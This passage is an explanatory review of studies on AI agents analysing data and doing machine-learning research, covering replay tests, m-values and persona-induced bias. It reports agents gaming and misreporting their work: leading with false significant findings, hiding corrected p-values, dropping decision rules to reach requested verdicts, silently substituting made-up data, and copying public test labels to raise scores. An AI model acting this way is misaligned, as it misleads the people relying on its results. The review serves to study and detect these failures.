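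Gunsilius and colleagues applied the test to survey data from 154,921 people in 46 countries. An imaginary researcher who worked with groups in favour of more open immigration asked the agent whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state, and told it to lead with the most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression for six questions about the government's responsibilities and reported the one about supporting the unemployed. Where immigrants' share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a p-value of 0.0123.

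In the reruns, Luna picked this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The calculation is

λ = 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 2.42

corrected p = 0.0123 × 2.42 ≈ 0.030.

So the agent had chosen partly by result, but the finding remains significant. Multiplying the p-value by six, the number of questions, would have given 0.074. The replay correction is smaller because Luna also chose this question fairly often when the result was not impressive. The replay multiplier is a rough estimate because the theory behind the test assumes that each subsample is a small part of a large dataset, and here each one contained 16 of 46 countries.

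Luna's finding was also unwelcome to the groups mentioned in the request. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that assigning agents opposing beliefs changed an older model's conclusions, but Gunsilius and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models.

### How well the correction works, and what it costs

In the simulated trials, the multiplier was much larger. Luna picked its original analysis again on about 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones, and the median multiplier was 19. At that multiplier, a reported p-value of 0.01 would become 0.19. After correction, 5 of the 99 datasets (5.1%) still gave a significant result, as did 6 of the 102 with placebo treatments (5.9%). These rates are close to the intended 5%, but with so few significant results, the true rates could easily be half or twice as high. The test counts a result as not significant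 when no rerun picks the original analysis, which happened in 19 of the 99 datasets.

The replay test can be checked more strictly when the selection rule is known, because the correct p-value can be calculated. In one such case, Luna followed an instruction, meant to imitate pressure from a client, to report a certain regression if its result was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative it could find. The replay test raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, and the exact value was 0.350. When Luna was told to report the same regression whatever the result, the multiplier was 1.00.

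The correction also makes real effects harder to find. Gunsilius and colleagues changed the simulation so that the programme raised employment after 12 months, which also affected hours, earnings and training. The table shows how often each method gave a significant result:

| True effect on employment | Test fixed in advance | Luna's program, run on fresh data | Replay test | Luna's own p-value |
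|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% | 100% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% | 100% |

The 100% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because in 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, Luna chose an outcome that the programme did not affect and still reported a significant result.

Each correction in these simulations took 240 or 640 reruns of the agent, and the one for the minimum-wage data described below took 3,000. Running the saved program is much faster than rerunning the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved program took to run.

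The test depends on several assumptions. The agent has to choose in much the same way on a small part of the data as on all of it. It has to describe its analysis truthfully, because the test uses these descriptions to find matches. The same analysis has to come up again reasonably often, which is unlikely if the request is as vague as "find me something interesting". The researcher has to write the request without looking at the data. If she reads the answer and asks the agent for a better one, she adds her own selection, which rerunning the agent cannot reproduce.

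None of this is necessary if the researcher can collect new data and run the chosen program on them once. Committing to an analysis before seeing the data also works, although *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that ordinary preregistration offers little protection when the data come from a language model that anyone can query before writing the plan.

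### The minimum wage in New Jersey

In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change its own. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. They compared the change in employment in New Jersey with the change in Pennsylvania (difference-in-differences) and found that employment had not fallen in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the same data and asked them to lead with the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses they could justify.

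Luna reported that the increase had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Card and Krueger's own main regression, which was similar, gave 2.30 jobs and a p-value of 0.055. The team then reran Luna and three stronger models on subsamples of 150 restaurants:

| Agent | Reported p-value | Same analysis, favourable subsamples | Same analysis, unfavourable subsamples | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
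|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

Luna's corrected p-value is still below 0.05, but the result is not significant under the replay test because the p-value's upper 95% bound, which allows for the limited number of reruns, is 0.052.

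The p-values from Luna's reruns cluster just below 0.05. Most of the cluster comes from changes to the specification, including the measure of employment. An analyst can, for example, count all staff or only full-time staff, with or without managers. Luna chose each of the four main measures at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not, and one of them 12.6 times as often. When another measure gave a smaller p-value, Luna still chose its default, full-time-equivalent staff without managers, 39% of the time. Two stronger models reviewed the analyses for methodological errors and in the end passed 99.5% of them, so a reviewer who saw only the final analysis would have found little to object to.

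Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification about 90% of the time, whatever the result. One explanation is that it remembered the original study, which it mentioned in 18.7% of its sessions. When the origin of the data was disguised, it still named the study in 10.6% of sessions. Its choices varied a little more, but the multiplier was 1.01, so memory does not seem to be the main reason. But a multiplier of 1 does not rule out an earlier selection, because a model that has learned a specification from a published paper will choose it on every subsample, even if the researchers originally picked it for its result.

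### Corrections the agents made themselves

Agents often noticed that they had run many tests and corrected for this unprompted. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and Holm's method is a slightly less strict version. Gunsilius and colleagues examined the four agents' reports on the simulated trials, in which every significant finding was false. The last four columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result.

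| Agent | Led with a significant result | Tests it said it ran (median) | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

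A Bonferroni correction for the more than 300 tests would have removed nearly all of these false findings. GPT-6.1 Sol always applied a correction when it led with a significant result, but three times out of four it left the corrected p-value out of the first 800 characters of its report. A reader who stopped there would usually have seen a significant effect and no specific reason to distrust it.

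Moving the corrected p-value to the top would not fully solve the problem, because the agents correct only for the tests they ran. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, including those it would have tried if the data had looked different. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. With a count of 6, the same p-value would have become about 0.16.

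Such corrections can also discard real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated trials in which the programme did raise employment and GPT-6.1 Sol reported the analysis of employment. The agent corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. The effect was significant in 30 of its reports. It would have been significant in 39 under a correction based on how the agent behaves when there is no effect. Whether a real effect still counted as significant thus depended partly on whether the agent happened to correct for its search in that trial.

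### Did the agents misunderstand, or comply?

The obvious objection is that the agents were following the request, which asked for a compelling finding to motivate the next study. That is exploratory work, so a wide search was legitimate. The agents also had to save a program that returned the p-value of the chosen test without repeating the search, so that p-value could hardly include a correction. The figures of 54% to 98% are based on these uncorrected p-values. They show how often someone who took the p-value at face value would be misled, but an agent that reports such a p-value may still understand that it means little.

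The openings of the reports are a fairer measure. About 83% of all Luna's reports opened with a false finding and no concrete reason to doubt it, compared with about 62% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 23% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 19% for Claude Opus 5.5 (combining two columns of the table). This measure is rather strict, because calling the finding exploratory did not count as a reason and some reports may have expressed doubts further down. Even so, the models differ much more by this measure than by their p-values. Over half of the significant findings from the two Claude models came with an opening statement that the result fails, for example because it is no longer significant after a correction.

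The agents' descriptions of their own search suggest that they know the rule. While analysing the immigration data, Luna called its further regressions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then chose the question about the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most compelling minimum-wage result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the ...". Yet the same model led with a significant result in 74% of the trials that contained no effect. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill from their resistance to pressure, and most of these failures look like failures to resist pressure.

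Gunsilius and colleagues did not run the control needed to be sure, which is to give the agents the same data without asking for a compelling finding. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a more neutral request, in which a product team asks whether an experiment's effect is significant. Eleven models had ten rounds to revise their analysis of experiments with no effect, and saw the estimated effect after each round. They reported a significant effect 11.1% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the analysis they had proposed before seeing any results. Searching still produced false positives, but far fewer than Gunsilius and colleagues found. The neutral wording may not be the only reason, because these models could change only the background variables they adjusted for and could not switch to another outcome.

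Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, let agents search more freely. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, built a forecasting model, and stated whether it would beat a forecast based on the historical average. The instructions allowed agents to answer that no model would. In 110 samples where returns could not be predicted, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that its model would beat the historical average in 34%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional test that corrects for the number of predictors found a signal in 8%.

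Nobody had told these agents to keep false positives to 5%, and they predicted a win whenever they thought it more likely than not. But they were overconfident even by that looser standard. Across samples with and without a signal, Opus gave the models it expected to win an average chance of 59%, and they won 41% of the time. For Sol the figures were 69% and 48%, and for Terra 66% and 35%. This looks like an error of judgement, since the request did not favour either answer.

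Liu then added one sentence, which told the agents to predict a win only if they could reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried, but did not explain how to do this.

| Agent | False positives, without and with the sentence | Weak real signals detected, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
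| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

(Liu ran Sol and Terra again without the sentence for this comparison, so their starting rates differ slightly from those above.)

The agents could therefore account for their search when told to, which supports the view that they know how to but do not do it by default. They were less reliable at judging how much stricter to be. Opus detected about as many real signals as a conventional test with a similar false positive rate, which would find 39% of them. Sol and Terra became far too cautious. Both found fewer signals than a conventional test that allows only 1% false positives, which would find about 25%.

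GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, made plainer mistakes. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave it eleven datasets with a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. They then shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. The agent still sometimes answered with a strong yes. In some of these runs it had misread what significance means, and in others it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Some of the questions began with a statement that the answer was probably yes, so deference to the user may explain part of this, but misreading a p-value is still a failure of understanding.

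In ordinary use, the person asking often wants a particular answer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product in live experiments. In some sessions, the experimenter hoped for a positive result and the agent suggested ways to get one, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. The operators now audit finished sessions for exclusions that someone added after seeing the results, and for cases where someone kept trying metrics or time windows until a result was significant.

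## Same data, opposite conclusions

Someone who asks an agent to analyse data often has an opinion about the answer, and the agent may pick it up from the request. In experiments published in July 2026, agents given opposite political views reported opposite effects from the same data. Two newer models did not do this in the only case anyone has rerun. However, asking an agent for supportive results can change its verdict even when its estimates stay the same.

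People also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. In one study, 73 research teams received the same international survey data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. George Borjas and Nate Breznau later found that a team's answer tended to match what its members already believed.

### Defensible disagreement and selection by result

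Analysts can reach different answers from the same data without doing anything wrong. The immigration question, for example, leaves open how to measure immigration. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (how many arrive in a given period). She can compare countries with one another or follow each country over time. A careful analyst could defend any of these choices, and they can lead to different answers.

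In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much agents disagree. They gave three datasets to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, and specified exactly which quantity to estimate. One question was whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. Even among analyses that passed an audit by another language model, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which control variables and election years the agent included. On the other two datasets, agents running different models often differed substantially in how frequently they judged the hypothesis supported, even with the same instructions. Much of the variation therefore arises without pressure from the user. Some of it is error, since the auditor rejected 23% of the analyses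 made under neutral instructions for faults such as invented results.

In selection by result, by contrast, the analyst prefers the flow measure because it gave the answer she wanted. Her report may be identical to that of a colleague who chose flows because the policy debate is about new arrivals, and who would have reported them whatever they showed. To tell the two apart, a reader needs a trace of the whole analysis or a rerun of the agent on other data, as in the replay test.

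### Giving agents an opinion

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave the immigration data to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. They assigned each agent a persona in a short paragraph. Half of the personas were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for welfare. The other half wanted the laws relaxed and believed that immigration does not undermine that support. All the agents received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told which result to report.

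Each agent designed and ran ten analyses in each of ten rounds, and could see the results of all earlier rounds. At the end it chose one of the 100 analyses as its main finding. Twenty agents per opinion did this for the immigration question and for three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. On the last two questions, the opposing agents were believers and sceptics.

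The opposing agents reported different results on all four questions. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 of the human teams. Both estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the two human camps differed by 2.8 percentage points and those of the two agent groups by 2.0, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. The agents' gap was similar when the researchers used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 instead, and when they told all agents exactly which quantity to estimate.

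The team then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The opposing agents still reported opposing effects, 0.8 points apart, so that gap must have come from the agents' choices.

The comparison with people is looser than the term "ideological gap" suggests. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, and labelled the strong believers anti-immigration. But someone can expect this effect without opposing immigration. The agents provide better evidence than the teams in one respect, because they differed only in one paragraph, while human teams with different beliefs may also differ in training or discipline.

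However, that paragraph told the agent that it approached empirical analysis from this perspective, and each round began with a reminder to recall the perspective. A user who mentions a political view once, in passing, applies much less pressure.

### How the opinion reached the result

Because the software logged all 100 analyses, Miao and colleagues could see when the agents diverged. In the first round, agents with opposing opinions got nearly the same results on average, on all four questions. A substantial gap opened over the next nine rounds, as the agents explored different kinds of analysis. It widened substantially again at the end, because the analysis an agent chose to report usually fitted its opinion better than its tenth-round analyses did on average.

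This timing helps show whether the agents chose methods for their results or disagreed about methods on principle. If the opinions had led agents to prefer different methods on principle, their results would probably have differed from the start. Instead, the results diverged after the agents had seen what each method showed.

In one example from the traces, two agents ran a simple regression and found nearly the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to look at changes within each country instead. The objection is sound, but it applied equally to the other agent's regression. Each agent's reasoning looks acceptable on its own, and the bias shows only when we compare how strictly the agents judged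 welcome and unwelcome evidence.

The odds of using immigration flows as the measure were also about 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. Analyses based on flows had about five times the odds of finding a positive effect, after adjusting for the other choices.

### What the reviewers saw

Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the 160 reported analyses for major methodological errors. It passed 137 of them (86%), and the results above cover only those 137. The pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposing opinions. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. In 31 of the 40 (78%), a majority of the reviewers passed the analysis.

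These figures are a rough measure of quality. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, but a reviewer who passed every analysis would have agreed on 31. Another agent had already checked each program and repaired its standard errors and p-values where necessary, so the 86% applies to the analyses after any repairs.

The reviewers saw a summary of one analysis, about as detailed as in a published paper, and nothing about the other 99, so better reviewers would not have solved the main problem.

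### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would give. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it).

Suppose there are 1,000 defensible analyses and 20 give a result at least as low as the reported one. The m-value is then 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value.

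A p-value describes uncertainty from how the data could have turned out differently under the same analysis, while an m-value describes uncertainty from the other choices an analyst could have made with the same data.

To estimate the m-value for the immigration question, the team collected more than 6,000 analyses from agents given positive, negative or neutral instructions, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. This cost about $100. Each result is a z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and counts as significant beyond about ±2. The middle 95% of z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of these data can find a significant effect in either direction.

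A result can have a small p-value without having a small m-value. GPT-6 Luna's finding that immigration lowers support for helping the unemployed had a p-value of 0.0123 and a z-statistic of −2.63. Gunsilius and colleagues compared this z-statistic with those from 811 analyses that Luna agents given different instructions had considered. About 12% were at least as low, which gives an m-value of 0.23. The result would be surprising if immigration had no effect, but it is ordinary among analyses of these data.

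But the replay test had shown that Luna chose this analysis partly for its result, so an unremarkable m-value does not rule out selection. A small m-value does not prove selection either, because a team that committed to an unusual method before seeing the data would get the same m-value as a team that searched for that method afterward.

Miao and colleagues also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams had picked at random from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

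Selective reporting is a plausible explanation, but there are others. The agents' analyses were corrected and reviewed before they entered the collection, and the human ones were not. Immigration varies only between countries and years, so a team that treated about 150,000 respondents as independent would get a huge z-statistic from that error alone. And about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never generated.

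Gunsilius and colleagues add that the m-value depends on whose analyses are in the collection. Including agents with extremely anti-immigration instructions could make a strongly negative result look ordinary, even with the data and the result unchanged. Miao and colleagues agree and recommend publishing the instructions with the m-value. Rebuilding the collection with Codex and GPT-5.4 left 93% of the human analyses on the same side of the 0.05 line, so switching the model mattered little.

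### The effect disappears in newer models

In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts. The last column gives the average z-statistic of the anti-immigration agents minus that of the pro-immigration agents, so a negative number means the results followed the assigned opinions.

| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive effect | Difference in z |
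|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original study | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | none | none | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | none | none | 0.2 |

(The original paper's text gives the first difference as −5.7. Gunsilius and colleagues read −4.2 from its chart.)

Gunsilius and colleagues had corrected the dataset, which might have explained a different outcome. But the old model, Sonnet 4.6, behaved much as before when rerun on the corrected data, so the change must come from the newer models. With 20 agents per opinion, a true rate of up to about 14% could still produce no cases, so a weak effect may remain. Nobody appears to have repeated the coffee, social media or gut bacteria experiments on these models.

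An agent that ignores a client's opinion may still let the results determine what it reports. Luna paid no attention to its assigned politics, but when asked for a compelling finding, it led with a significant effect on nearly every dataset that contained no real effect. On the immigration data, 13 of 20 Luna runs for a pro-immigration think tank led with the same finding about the unemployed, which was unwelcome to the client. With a matching anti-immigration request, 11 of 20 runs led with that finding. The search for a clear result affected which finding Luna chose, but the client's politics apparently did not.

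Two other studies suggest that the original effect depended on more than the age of the model. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gave the same immigration question to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5. When the prompt described a researcher with anti-immigration views, both agents changed their methods, but their estimates and verdicts stayed about the same overall. Bertran and colleagues, whose models were older than Sonnet 4.6, found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told it was implausible. Neither experiment is directly comparable with that of Miao and colleagues, whose agents had to run 100 analyses, were reminded of their opinion in every round and could report only one result. Those conditions probably made the effect larger.

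Many findings about language models fade like this. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Within 15 months of publication, most of the 50 no longer held or had become much weaker.

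The expired findings mostly described failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had also expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had grown stronger, so we can't assume that every kind of deference will disappear. An expired finding may still hold for some models, because expiry is judged by the trend across all of them.

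Academic publishing is slow by comparison. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models, and the median age of the models at publication was 15.6 months. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) adds that a ranking of models may change with the next release, while a finding about people or institutions stays informative for much longer. Miao and colleagues make both kinds of claim. Their figure of 72% describes Claude Sonnet 4.6, while their observation that a reviewer cannot detect selection from one finished analysis applies to any model and to people.

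### When the user asks for a supportive answer

A user can also openly request a particular result. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues studied this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 Stanford technical report covering 640 sessions based on four papers and eight prompts. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of this study and the one by Bertran and colleagues, ordinary requests and hints about the desired direction shifted the estimates only modestly. Larger shifts required explicit prompts that got around the agents' usual restraint and led them to inflate their estimates.

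This restraint is some evidence that the agents recognise p-hacking when a user proposes it. But it depends on the agents seeing that a request is improper, so it offers little protection against requests that sound innocent, like the one for a compelling finding.

Bertran and colleagues varied the agent's instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for support. From the first of these conditions to the last, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on data from an experiment with programmers. Much of the increase came from the instructions to seek confirmation.

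This pressure left more evidence than the opinions in Miao and colleagues' study did. The auditor, which read each agent's full transcript, rejected 57% of the analyses under the strongest pressure, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejections rose from 5% to 48%. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have shared some blind spots with the agents. Even among the analyses it accepted, the results varied with the instructions.

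Alizadeh and colleagues looked at an agent's estimates separately from the verdict it draws from them. An analyst needs a decision rule to turn estimates into a verdict, such as accepting the hypothesis only if at least four of six survey questions show a significant negative effect. When Claude Code was prompted to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs with a supportive verdict rose from 10% to 90%, but the distribution of its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code did this by leaving out the decision rule rather than by adopting a more lenient one.

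The neutral runs suggest why Claude Code did not need new estimates. In those runs, it averaged 53 analyses, and about 19% of its estimates were negative and significant, so a typical run contained roughly ten results that seemed to support the hypothesis. About 77% of the estimates were compatible with no effect. An agent that drops its rule can describe those ten results and omit the rest without changing any numbers.

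Alizadeh and colleagues report this reversal only for Claude Code. The agent was following an explicit instruction, so the reversal does not show that it misread its own results. But a later reader who never sees the prompt could be misled, because rerunning the code would reproduce every estimate even though the verdict is unreliable. To catch the problem, the reader would need to know what rule the agent had set before it saw the estimates, and apply that rule to all of them.

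Human researchers do not always follow such a rule either. Across the 73 teams in the original project, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

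## Machine-learning experiments: baselines, leaked data and selected results

Unlike an agent that analyses a finished dataset, an agent that does machine-learning research picks the benchmark (a standard set of test problems), the metric, the baseline and the number of training runs. A bad choice of any of these can make a useless method look good. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes a controlled experiment for each of four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only the favourable metric, and selecting results by their test scores.

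The tests covered two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task and return a finished paper. Both are scaffolds around ordinary language models that have since been superseded.

Luo and colleagues invented the task so that no model could have seen it in training. A program receives a row of coloured shapes and must decide whether the row obeys a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". Because they wrote the rules and labels, they knew how well a legitimate method could do.

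### Easy benchmarks and flattering metrics

In the benchmark experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from very easy to extremely hard. The datasets had random names, and the only clue to their difficulty was the accuracy that the best earlier method had supposedly reached on each. As a control, Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment without those accuracies. The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research plans in each condition, and about a third of the plans named their datasets. With the accuracies, 47.1% of its selections came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% without them, which is about what chance would give.

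So the system used the accuracies to find easier datasets. However, its instructions were to explain how the datasets matched its "algorithm's strengths", which encourages choosing datasets that favour the algorithm. Also, if earlier methods did well on a dataset, there is little room to beat them.

Agent Laboratory ignored how difficult the datasets were. In 82.4% of the runs in which it selected datasets, it took the first four on the list. The list was in random order, so this did not favour its own method, but choosing this way gives no reason to think that the four datasets made a good test.

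For the metric experiment, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. They then flipped some test labels so that one metric was lower than the other. A system that picks metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher one.

Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the shape metric was listed first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape metric was lower than the colour metric. When the colour metric was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape metric in the other three. The shape metric was the higher one in those three runs, which is consistent with misuse but could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40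 runs and neither in 16, where it used other measures such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, although ten runs per condition may be too few to catch an occasional case.

### Test data that leaks into training

Data leakage means that information about the test data influences training, so the test score no longer measures performance on new cases. To detect it, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that always predicts the true label disagrees with every flipped one, so it scores 80% or 70%. A score well above that ceiling means that the method had access to the flipped labels or that the system tested it on other data. In one run of Agent Laboratory, the method scored 99.6% on clean training data and 79.8% on test data with 20% of the labels flipped, as expected of a method that learned the true rule without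 leakage.

Neither system trained on the test data in its 20 runs. But six runs scored above the ceiling, five of them by The AI Scientist v2, and three of those reached 100%. In these runs the system had replaced the supplied dataset with a small part of it or with made-up data. Agent Laboratory also made up data in a run that stayed below the ceiling, in order to prototype faster, according to its logs. Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose these changes, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either, so a reader would think the method had solved a benchmark on which it had not been properly tested.

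Comparing scores with the ceiling can expose only severe leakage. Nine of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 60% on a task where guessing would give 50%, so a gain of a few points from leaked data would have gone unnoticed.

More recent models still substitute data. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), every model that received an empty dataset generated synthetic data instead of reporting that the task was impossible. The models differed only in whether they disclosed that they had done so.

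Agents also use test labels when a user keeps pressing for a better score. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 34 machine-learning tasks with visible labels in a public test file. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the score on that file and asked for a higher one. According to a GPT-5.4 judge, the model exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, usually by copying them or training on them. More capable models did this more often, and GPT-5.4 itself did it in 97% of its runs.

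In a smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on the public file in all ten runs, but averaged about 81% on hidden data. The user had asked only for a better public score, so the models followed the request literally. In a further test, explicit instructions against exploitation reduced the rate of exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect on another task, where one paragraph telling agents about a hidden test set stopped them from memorising answers. Like the agents that analysed investment data and corrected for their search, these agents could follow the rule but often did not apply it unless told to.

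### Choosing the winner by its test score

Selecting on test data causes a subtler error, because every individual score can be correct. Suppose an agent tries twenty methods that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on the same 1,000 items. The standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

If the methods' errors are independent, the highest of twenty scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The agent therefore reports 82.4%, which is about 2.4 points too high, for a method that is no better than the other nineteen.

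Testing the winner once on 1,000 fresh items shows this, because its expected score is again 80%. The fresh score will be lower than its winning score about 95% of the time.

Real methods often fail on the same items, which reduces the bias. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls by half, to 1.2 points. A larger test set also reduces the bias, to about 0.7 points with 10,000 items and independent errors.

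Luo and colleagues examined whether the two systems select in this way. Each system has a component that compares finished experiments and picks the most promising one. The researchers gave it five experiments, ranked so that the one with the best training and validation results also had the best test score. (Validation data are data that researchers may use repeatedly to compare versions.) They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A component that ignored test scores would keep choosing the same experiment. The table shows how often it chose each one in 200 trials per condition:

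| Rank by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

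Both components clearly used the test scores. A careful researcher might also hesitate over an experiment with excellent validation results and a terrible test score, since the contrast suggests a bug. But a sound design would hide test scores from whatever makes the choice. The scaffolds' developers decided to show them, so this is weak evidence about whether the language models understand why test data should stay hidden.

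Repeatedly selecting models on the same validation set does not always do much harm. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight tasks by repeatedly checking a validation set, while a third set of data stayed hidden. When the agents were given a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches, the improvements largely carried over to the hidden data. A fresh agent without the validation data could mostly reproduce them from a description of at most 32 tokens, which is too short to include many quirks of the validation set.

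In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. Its choices could then depend on the validation data only through a list of yes-or-no answers. If *N* is the number of possible lists, *n* the number of validation items and δ the accepted risk of error, then

|validation accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*).

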